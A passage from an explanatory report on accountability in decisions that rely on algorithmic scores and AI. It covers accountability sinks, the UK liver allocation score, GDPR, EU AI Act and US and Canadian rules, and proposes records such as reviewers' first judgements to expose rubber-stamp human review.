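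Danaher would allow a formula to carry the decision only for tragic choices, with a system that people have good reason to think reliable, and after an open discussion of whether to delegate at all. Social insurance could compensate people the system unexpectedly harms, without anyone having to find a culprit.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce responsibility. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that two farmers who cannot agree how to split a field can be blameless for going to an arbitrator, even if the arbitrator divides it badly.

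That reply is a better defence of the farmers than of the managers, because the farmers bind only themselves, while the managers choose a system for patients who may have had no say. The managers also choose, or accept, what the system should maximise, which is a large part of the tragic choice. Many official decisions are not tragic. For example, whether an Australian welfare recipient had earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight was a question of fact. Danaher also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better than one that makes every trade-off explicit, but an opaque system would lack one of the main advantages of a published rule.

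### Davies on accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses the term "accountability sink" for a structure in which nobody can trace a decision to someone able to change it. One of his examples is an airline passenger who loses a seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant can only apply the company's policy and will not connect the passenger with anyone who could change it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes the book's central condition, that a sink "has to break a link" so that the affected person's response never influences the system.

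Davies also proposes that people are accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this standard, a bail judge who cites a score uses it as a shield but is not part of an accountability sink, because the judge can still release the defendant. The Houston teachers faced something closer to a sink, because the district told them it would not correct an individual score.

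In the blog post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers create some accountability sinks deliberately to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on an industrial scale. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he adds that managers receive far more information than they can handle, so they let each part of an organisation run itself as long as it appears to work and stays within its budget. As a result, complaints about single cases may never reach them.

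Davies set out to write about how bad managers were. After about a year he concluded that a modern economy cannot work if individuals make every decision personally, and that people often want consistency, as when a judge follows written law instead of personal preference. He most wants to restore people's ability to reach those who make decisions about them, which does not require finding one person to blame for everything.

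### What the formula leaves to people

Even an automatic rejection depends on someone's choice. *Accountability sinks* describes a credit company whose plastic cards had room for 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applicants instead of redesigning the card, and the applicants never learned why. No one had considered whether they could repay a loan, and the team could have reversed its decision.

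Cases also arise that a rule's makers did not foresee. In 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport without import papers, and airport staff, following a government order to destroy them, put them in an industrial shredder. The airline KLM later called this an "assessment mistake" by its employees. Davies points out that the only safeguard was a vague hope that workers who normally had to obey would refuse a sufficiently grotesque order. A real safeguard would have been someone they could call who had the authority to stop it.

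Allowing exceptions brings back discretion, which the bail study gives some reason to distrust. It may be better to send unusual cases to a few people who have time, fresh information and a duty to record their reasons than to let every official depart from the rule at will.

A person who has been harmed may want an answer as well as money. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate about responsibility gaps depends partly on how much weight to give reactive attitudes such as resentment. If resentment is partly a demand for a reply, Danaher's insurance fund would not satisfy it. The reply should come from someone who can explain the decision and, if it was wrong, change it, whether or not that person deserves punishment. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that AI can produce another decision for very little money, while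 each disputed one may need individual attention. Providing replies is therefore expensive, because an agency that automates its decisions would have to keep enough staff to examine the complaints.

### Telling a legitimate rule from an excuse

An official who applies a rule that an answerable body openly adopted can fairly say, "I followed the rule." Someone who cites an output to hide a choice cannot. These conditions help to distinguish them:

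- A named body chose the formula, can change it and must defend it to outside overseers. In the cancelled humanities grants, the letters carried the name of an acting chair who had not made the decisions.
- Before using the formula, the body published what it predicts, where the thresholds are and which interests it puts first.
- Officials apply it consistently and record departures. Judges who cite a score when it helps them and ignore it when it doesn't, as Esthappan described, do not meet this condition.
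- Outsiders can test the results, and the body corrects faults they find.
- An affected person can ask for an exception from someone with the power to grant it, and complaints reach the people who can change the formula.

These conditions show only whether officials can honestly rely on a rule, because an open rule can still be bad or unlawful. A rule can also meet some of the conditions and fail others. England's exam grades, for example, followed a published method, but pupils had almost no way to obtain an exception.

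### The British liver score

The allocation of donor livers in the United Kingdom is a harder case, because there are too few livers and a patient who does not get one may die. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant replaced regional matching of adult patients with a national system, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The aim was to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

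The system's Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without it, but counts only the next five years. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would survive four of those years without a transplant and all five with one. The benefit is counted as one year, even if the transplant would add 35. A 60-year-old who would survive one year without a transplant and four and a half with one has a benefit of three and a half years, and so ranks higher.

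Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the system appears to discriminate by age, and that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they become. But after the score was introduced, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became similar across age groups, although donor livers shifted from younger patients to older ones.

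The scheme does well on ownership and correction. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that the organisation updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, it changed the formula so that being in hospital no longer affected part of a patient's score. Outsiders have also tested the formula, and a 2023 letter in the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reported results that did not make sense. According to the British Liver Trust, a formal review was to include the views of patients and the public and send its recommendations to the medical director and senior managers.

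The scheme is less good at stating its trade-offs. "Years of life gained" sounds as if it would favour the young, and only readers who know about the five-year limit will see why it may not. American officials debated a similar problem more openly. Starting in 2003, UNOS, which led the rewriting of the US kidney formula, held several public debates, and Stanford HAI reports that they covered fairness by age and race as well as years of life gained.

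Exceptions are the most doubtful part. Hakeem and Gupta (2026) report that the UK's National Appeals Panel approved appeals for 118 adults, 95 of whom received a transplant. They describe the panel's role as widening access to transplants, which may not help someone who is already on the list but keeps scoring too low. In the United States, by contrast, OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* refers to reviewers who consider requests for an exception score, so a hospital can ask them to change a patient's score.

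A surgeon who tells a patient that the liver went to someone with a higher score is not hiding a personal choice. But if a 30-year-old asks why the score leaves out survival beyond five years, NHS Blood and Transplant cannot answer by pointing to the score, because it adopted the formula that sets that limit.

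## What does the law require officials to record and explain?

An institution can avoid some legal duties by saying that a human made the decision, though it can rarely do so by saying that a machine did. Many rules apply only when software decides alone or when its output is the main basis for a decision, so adding a reviewer may take a decision outside the rules, even if that person approves everything. Canada's directive on automated decisions and California's law on AI-written police reports are exceptions, because they apply even when a human makes the final decision or signs the report.

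| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must record or explain what | Who can see it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Whoever makes an automated decision must explain how it used the person's data | The affected person; regulators and courts | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; compensation |
| EU AI Act | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems must keep logs; users must explain the system's role | Regulators see the logs; the affected person gets the explanation | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
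| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | In force since 2016 | Judges must give reasons beyond the risk score | The defendant and appeal courts | An appeal court can overturn the sentence |
| US memo M-25-21 | In force | Federal agencies must list their AI uses and assess high-impact ones | The public sees the list | The agency must stop a use that breaks the rules |
| California SB 947 | Starts on 1 July 2027 | Employers must tell employees when a system was the primary basis for discipline or dismissal | The employee | $500 per violation, plus court remedies |
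| California SB 524 | In force since January 2026 | Police must disclose AI use in a report and keep the first draft | Readers see the disclosure; courts may obtain the draft | No specific penalty |
| Canada's directive | In force | Federal departments must publish an impact assessment and explain refusals | The public and the affected person | Internal government measures |

Under both European laws, each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Germany, for example, does not fine its authorities under the GDPR, so a welfare office there may never face the large fines in the table.

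### When an institution blames the machine

Courts usually hold whoever uses a machine responsible for its output. In 2024 Air Canada denied liability for its website chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong advice about refunds on bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. Judge McMahon treated ChatGPT's answers in much the same way in the humanities grants case.

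The argument did succeed in an Australian tax case. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum of about A$839,000. He relied on the letter and paid, but the office then demanded more interest. It said an official had typed details into a template, but nobody had decided to waive the interest. In 2018 a federal appeal court agreed by two to one. It held that the letter did not bind the office, because a decision requires a mental process and no official had gone through one. The dissenting judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

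### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that an earlier European directive regulated automated decisions and that the GDPR expanded the protection.

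Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an obvious way for institutions to avoid it is to add a human reviewer. Yet *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. European data protection authorities tried to make this avoidance harder in guidelines they adopted in 2018. The authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

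The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have to explain the outcome, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

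The same reasoning could apply to a public agency that buys a fraud score from a company and whose caseworkers almost always follow it. The company could then owe the affected person an explanation, even though caseworkers signed the decision. The court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, which suggests that override rates will be important evidence. An agency whose caseworkers often overrode the score would be in a stronger position, even if nearly all the overrides made decisions harsher, as in Kentucky.

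The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the rule. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, a law that took effect on 5 February 2026 replaced a general ban with a system of safeguards. But the new law treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a rubber stamp should not count as human involvement.

### What a European explanation must contain

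When Article 22 covers a decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the assessment had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not.

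In the earlier example of an office that refuses benefits because an applicant scored 68 against a threshold of 70, "you scored below 70" would probably fail this test. The office might instead explain that a missed rent payment took off five points, and that the applicant would otherwise have passed. The applicant could then show that the payment had arrived. But this explanation would not reveal why the office chose 70, or whether the caseworker had thought about the case.

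Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The company therefore cannot issue a blanket refusal, though the person may still not see everything.

These rights could change because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendments as still under negotiation.

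### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists.

An institution may still argue that its system is not high-risk. A listed system is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The company that supplies the system makes this assessment itself and must document it. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so most risk scores should remain in the high-risk category.

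Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under Article 14, suppliers must design the system so that reviewers can override its output or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign the review to people with the necessary training and authority.

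These articles do not generally require logs to show who reviewed an output, whether they disagreed with it, or why. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Its logs must identify the people who verified a match, and the Act normally requires two people to do so. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Robodebt recipients had to answer claims about wages from several years earlier, and an agency that kept logs for only six months would have deleted them long before such a dispute.

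These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It is unclear whether anybody can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

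### "Considering" a score and relying on it

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The court required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required the background report for the judge to include written warnings that the developer keeps the method secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had found that the tool may rate minority offenders too high.

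The chief justice wrote separately to stress that a court may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because a judge's written reasons cannot show how much the score influenced the sentence. The judge's other reasons may also not be independent of the score. COMPAS scores are based partly on criminal history, so a judge who cites both a high score and a long record may be counting the same convictions twice.

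Under Memo M-25-21, the White House instruction on federal AI, a use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Homeland Security has used this test to keep many tools out of the high-impact class. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the required practices for high-impact uses. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system. The memo sets no fine, and it leaves enforcement mostly to the agencies themselves and the White House.

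People harmed by a federal decision may get more information through older law. An agency that defends a decision in court usually has to produce the record behind it, whether or not it used AI. The humanities grant holders obtained Fox's prompt and spreadsheets this way, but they had to sue to get them.

### What "primarily relies" means in California

California's SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal by private employers and by the state, cities and school districts. According to the full text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* page, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer "primarily relies" on an output, a human must corroborate it. The employer must not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee may ask for a description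 of the personal data the system used.

The law does not define "primarily relies", though CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) confirms that the phrase triggers the review, notice and access duties. Suppose a transit agency's software flags a bus driver for dismissal because of harsh braking. A manager reads the flag, two passenger complaints and an old evaluation, and dismisses the driver. One possible test is whether the flag carried more weight than the other evidence combined. Another is whether the manager would have dismissed the driver without the flag. A court will have to choose between these tests, which could give different answers. For example, the manager might say that the complaints alone justified dismissal, but might never have opened the file without the flag.

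An employer has good reason to say that it relied mainly on something other than an automated system, since it then does not have to give notice. SB 947 partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once a plaintiff shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who gets no notice may not know that a system was used. The clause that shifts the burden also first refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main duties cover discipline and termination, so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses somebody.

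The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the June version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation." It also let workers see the system's actual output, the name of its vendor, any other evidence the employer had used and any impact assessments. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty sensor on the bus creates a false braking record, the manager can use that record to confirm the flag.

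The notice must state that a human "reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). It does not have to give the output or the reasons for the dismissal, so an employer could send nearly the same notice to everyone. Earlier drafts let workers sue on their own, but the legislature removed this, as the successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* page show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law. The $500 penalty alone would do little to deter a large employer, but a court can add an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

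Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. His concern is fair, since workers might ignore notices if they received one for every scheduling program. But if notice is required only for decisions that rest primarily on a system, the employer initially decides whether it must disclose using one.

### Police reports drafted by AI

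Some police forces use language models to write reports from body-camera recordings. These reports can influence whether prosecutors bring charges, and officers may rely on them when testifying months later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of SB 524 that officers may trust the technology too much and check the text less critically.

SB 524 requires officers to disclose when they used AI to write a police report and to take responsibility for its contents. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* requires the disclosure to name every AI program used and state that the report "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police force must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record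 of who used the AI and which recordings the draft was based on.

The first draft matters because the disclosure does not show which words came from the software. Suppose the final report describes a driver as "agitated", and the driver's lawyer asks why. If the word is in the first draft, the lawyer can ask whether the officer noticed any agitation or just left the software's word in place. If the officer added it later, the officer cannot blame the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that this technology is built to obscure which parts the AI wrote, and that keeping the first draft should help lawyers, judges and supervisors identify them.

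The rule has gaps. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* page defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer types a rough account and asks a chatbot to improve it, the police force might argue that it had no such draft to keep. A defendant's access to the draft also depends on the ordinary rules of evidence, and the draft does not show how long the officer spent checking it. Still, when an officer uses the software in the usual way, the rule preserves evidence that can contradict a later excuse, which few of the other rules do.

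### Canada's graded duties

Canada's federal directive deals most directly with the claim that a human made the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, and it covers scores, recommendations and summaries that a system gives the officer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests the directive may also extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

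The directive does not cover systems that only automate calculations or apply clear criteria in legislation. That exemption should not apply to something like Robodebt's averaging, though a department might call it a calculation, because no law required Australian officials to treat average income as actual income. The directive also excludes national security systems and some important users of automation, such as the Canada Revenue Agency.

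Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duties depend on a system's impact level, from I to IV. Systems at Levels I and II can decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision and be involved at specific points before it. Outside experts review systems from Level II upward, and the department publishes their findings or a summary. A Level III system needs approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

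According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, a department works out the level itself by answering a questionnaire. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the safeguard questions up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If it has 62 safeguard points, just over 80%, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. It then drops to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Departments can therefore be allowed to remove one of the most important safeguards because they have enough others, although rewarding safeguards is sensible. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that knows little about its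 supplier's model could therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

The department must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can at least question the answers. Enforcement is weaker because the government polices itself, although the directive allows any measure available under Canada's Financial Administration Act, and both departments and individual officials can face consequences. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that sells digital services to governments, reports that the directive's own reviews criticised the lack of independent enforcement. According to the guide, older systems had to comply with the latest version by 24 June 2026.

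The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document human overrides and use them to find faults. It also proposed that a person refused a benefit be told how officers had used the system's output. The department would then have to explain what its officers did with the score, as well as the score itself.

### Nominal review and borrowed reasons

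Most of these rules depend on how much an output influenced the person making the decision, whether the test is "solely", "primarily", "a principal basis" or "determinative". Outsiders can rarely observe that influence, so they have to infer it from what the institution wrote down.

Requiring a human to make the final decision avoids arguments about how much the algorithm influenced it, but does not ensure a meaningful review. A caseworker who approves 200 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. That might be enough time to check an address, but not to reconsider whether a family needs a child-welfare investigation. The caseworker would still formally meet Canada's requirement for a human final decision, although the directive also requires training and earlier human involvement.

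Requiring reasons does not solve the problem either. A reviewer can repeat the score in words, so that "high risk" becomes "I was concerned about the likelihood of reoffending". Increasingly, a language model could also write the reasons after the official has accepted its recommendation. Even if the text discussed every relevant fact, a court would not know whether any of them influenced the official. An affected person can still challenge false statements in such reasons, but the reasons are better evidence of how the institution defends a decision than of how it made the decision.

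### Evidence held by vendors

Even an honest agency may be unable to explain a decision if another company holds the evidence. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes how organisations often record only the inputs and outputs of an AI service, so their logs omit the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved and the thresholds. Suppliers also update their models, so if someone challenges a decision months later, the agency may get a different answer to the same question and be unable to recover the original system. The AI Act will only partly fix this, because it requires agencies to keep only the logs under their control.

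American courts have disagreed about how much secrecy is acceptable. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis had enough protection because he could check his own answers and the public records that went into his score, although neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighed them. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let the Houston teachers' claim go to trial, reasoning that they could not fairly contest a dismissal without being able to check the score behind it. If the vendor's secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the court thought the district would have to abandon the policy, but the vendor would not have to reveal its formula. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

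That approach puts the burden on the institution that chose a secret tool, but it works only for people who can afford to bring a case. Canada's directive is meant to secure the evidence earlier. Under its 2023 text, a department using proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version, and the government must keep the right to test the system and to let outsiders audit it. A supplier of a hosted AI model may be unwilling to hand over a copy at any price, so a department may have to choose between complying and using the model. The right of access also belongs to the government, so a person whom the system has wrongly refused needs the department, an auditor or a court to exercise that right for them.

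## Which records would make the human decision visible?

The most informative record would be the reviewer's judgement, saved before the tool shows its output. Comparing it with the final decision shows whether the reviewer moved towards the tool's answer. Under most of the legal tests, outsiders have to infer this. Other records can show who set the threshold, which prompts an official tried, and how many mistakes remain in cases that nobody appealed. Experiments support keeping a few of these records, while the case for the rest is based on reasoning and on what courts and inquiries have uncovered.

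Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a decision process reviewable if the people running it keep the records others need to judge whether it was lawful and worked as intended. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was the right one. An official can take advice but cannot hand over the whole decision. The official must also consider the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. A court can check much of this without understanding how a model works if it can see the input data, the output and what the official did next.

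Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For a benefits tool, the records would cover why the office wanted it, which models developers tried and discarded, what each caseworker saw and did, and what auditors later found. At the decision stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice often departs from the manual. For example, caseworkers may not read every file, even if a rule requires it.

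They also warn against storing everything. An overseer who receives a million log entries may learn less than one who receives ten relevant ones, and an agency can deliberately hide an embarrassing choice this way. Their framework sets out what agencies should consider at each stage, but they did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

Busuioc (2020) points out in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that when a tool informs a human decision, overseers have to examine both how the tool reached its output and what part the output played in the decision. An agency could explain every weight in its formula without showing whether the caseworker thought about the case.

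### The reviewer's first judgement

Suppose a benefits office makes reviewers enter a provisional decision before they see the tool's recommendation. In 1,000 cases, their provisional decisions differ from the recommendation in 150, and their final decisions differ in 30. If no reviewer who first agreed with the tool later disagreed, reviewers changed 120 decisions to match it. An office that stored only final decisions would report 97% agreement and could not tell how often reviewers had changed their decisions to match the tool.

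The office can then look for payslips and other evidence in the 150 disputed cases to find out who was right. The table gives invented results for two offices with the same agreement rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the tool | 97% | 97% |
| 120 changed judgements: tool right / reviewer's first judgement right | 80 / 40 | 45 / 75 |
| 30 judgements the reviewers kept: tool right / reviewer right | 12 / 18 | 12 / 18 |
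| Wrong final decisions among the 150 | 52 | 87 |
| Wrong decisions if reviewers had kept every first judgement | 92 | 57 |
| Wrong decisions if they had always followed the tool | 58 | 93 |

In Office A, seeing the recommendation helped the reviewers, who did slightly better than the tool alone would have. Office B's reviewers would have made 30 fewer mistakes without seeing the recommendation. Their managers would have good reason to ask why people with sound judgement kept abandoning it.

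This check works best when the correct answer later becomes known. Payslips can show whether a claimant was eligible, but if a bail judge switches from release to detention, researchers would need a statistical estimate, as in the study of 62 bail judges. The 850 cases in which the reviewer and the tool agreed from the start may also contain errors, which this record does not reveal.

A changed judgement also does not show why the reviewer changed it. The reviewer may have learned something from the tool, or may have wanted cover. An office could try to separate the two by asking reviewers, once they have seen the output, how likely they now think it is that the claimant is eligible. A reviewer who still thinks the claimant is probably eligible but refuses the claim has not been persuaded by the tool. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model who jails a defendant against their own better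 judgement would produce the same pattern. So would someone who was obeying an instruction or saving effort, so the office would still have to check whether such cases are concentrated where overriding the tool is riskiest for the reviewer.

Some evidence suggests that committing to a view before seeing an algorithm's suggestion improves decisions as well as documenting them. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision first. In the 2021 experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the AI, so staff may resent the extra step. Both experiments tested members of the public on laboratory tasks, with no one's job at stake.

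Asking for a first judgement can also change decisions in ways nobody intended. In the 1970s experiment with the US Board of Parole, members who had to write down their own estimate of a prisoner's chances postponed cases for longer, even when they saw no score. An agency could test for this effect among its staff by asking for first judgements in a random half of cases and comparing the results.

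Reviewers can defeat the practice by guessing the tool's output and entering that, or by typing the same placeholder every time. First judgements that match the tool's output suspiciously often in difficult cases would be a warning sign. The practice fails completely if the tool has already influenced what the reviewer sees. Someone who reads an AI-written summary of an interview before recording a "first" judgement has based that judgement on the AI's selection of facts.

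### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In the department's description, quoted by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, the tool uses business rules to search a wide pool of records and suggest which immigration action staff might consider next. Managers can narrow the pool to suit "operational demands or priorities", and the results appear in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office says that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and that IPIC "provides recommendations only".

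According to the Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023), staff can also put a recommendation on hold. The screen shows them details such as the person's nationality, gender and date of birth. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the campaign group's August 2025 complaint to the ICO about how IPIC and a second tool process migrants' personal data on a large scale.

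Having no targets removes one reason to accept recommendations, but rejecting one may still take more work than accepting it. Suppose an officer handles 60 recommendations a day and doubts 12 of them. If a rejection requires a four-minute explanation and an acceptance requires only a click, rejecting all 12 takes 48 minutes. An officer who is behind schedule could save that time by accepting them. Staff would still be free to reject recommendations, as the Home Office says, but the file would contain no sign of the officer's doubts.

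Other agencies have made one choice harder for staff than the other. Kentucky's judges and federal parole board members had to explain only their departures from a recommendation or guideline, and Allegheny's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close certain high-scoring cases but not to investigate them. The county had a serious argument for its rule, since a wrongly closed case could leave a child in danger. But an agency that makes a choice harder should expect staff to make it less often. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

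The obvious correction is to ask reviewers the same question whether they accept or reject the tool's recommendation. Reviewers can answer a general request for reasons with "I agree with the recommendation", which doesn't explain the decision. It would be better to ask which fact in the file counted most and whether the tool had it. An auditor can check an answer such as "the March payslip, which the tool did not have". If the reviewer can't name any fact beyond the score, the agency at least learns that the score decided the case.

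### When having to explain helps

Asking people for reasons improves their decisions only if it makes them think harder, and the experiments on this are discouraging, given how popular accountability is. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes how heavily people can rely on a machine. In one of its experiments, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map markers. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

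On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and 23% followed all six. On six other occasions the aid failed to report an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid still raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100. Nobody in this experiment needed protection from blame, so it is evidence only about automation bias.

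Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a similar setting in 2000. Participants who expected to be held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. The result is encouraging, but the participants were students and the task had clearly correct answers. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that little research covers the two together and considers it unclear whether findings about people who answer to one another apply when automation is involved.

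The details matter because most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, according to the psychologist Philip Tetlock in an interview with Government Executive (2017). The exception is that people think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock found that people who learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their views often analysed it with special care and noticed facts that did not fit, which he calls "preemptive self-criticism". Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the experiments adds that the audience should care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about a particular result.

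People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Reviewers who know that their manager bought the tool and wants it to succeed are in a similar position. Making them explain their decisions to that manager could make them defer to the tool more.

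These findings support a design in which reviewers know from the start that someone may ask them about any case, whatever they decide. An agency could draw cases at random and have an auditor from outside the reviewer's line of management ask how the reviewer reached the decision. The auditor would need to hide any preference for more or fewer overrides. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish answering for how one decides from answering for the outcome. The distinction matters for bail and child welfare, where a careful decision can still end in tragedy. No experiment described here has tested the whole design on officials who use AI.

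### The decider and whoever set the threshold

A decision can carry the name of someone who didn't make it, as the humanities grant letters carried the acting chair's. A more reliable record would take the reviewer's identity from the login used when the decision was made. If a supervisor later changed the result, the system would add the supervisor's name and the time and keep the original entry.

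The same record should name the person who set the threshold and give the date, the reason and the alternatives. For a benefits threshold of 70, the entry might show that the head of the benefits department chose it in March to stay within budget, and that a threshold of 65 would have admitted 400 more people. An applicant with a score of 68 could then complain to someone able to change the rule. Naming only the reviewer is not enough. With IPIC, if managers narrow the pool of cases, a record of who clicked "accept" doesn't identify whoever decided which migrants' cases the reviewer saw.

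The evidence for naming the people who made a decision comes from cases such as England's exam grades, where the government's published direction showed that blaming a "mutant algorithm" was a bad excuse. It is not known whether naming managers also leads them to choose better thresholds.

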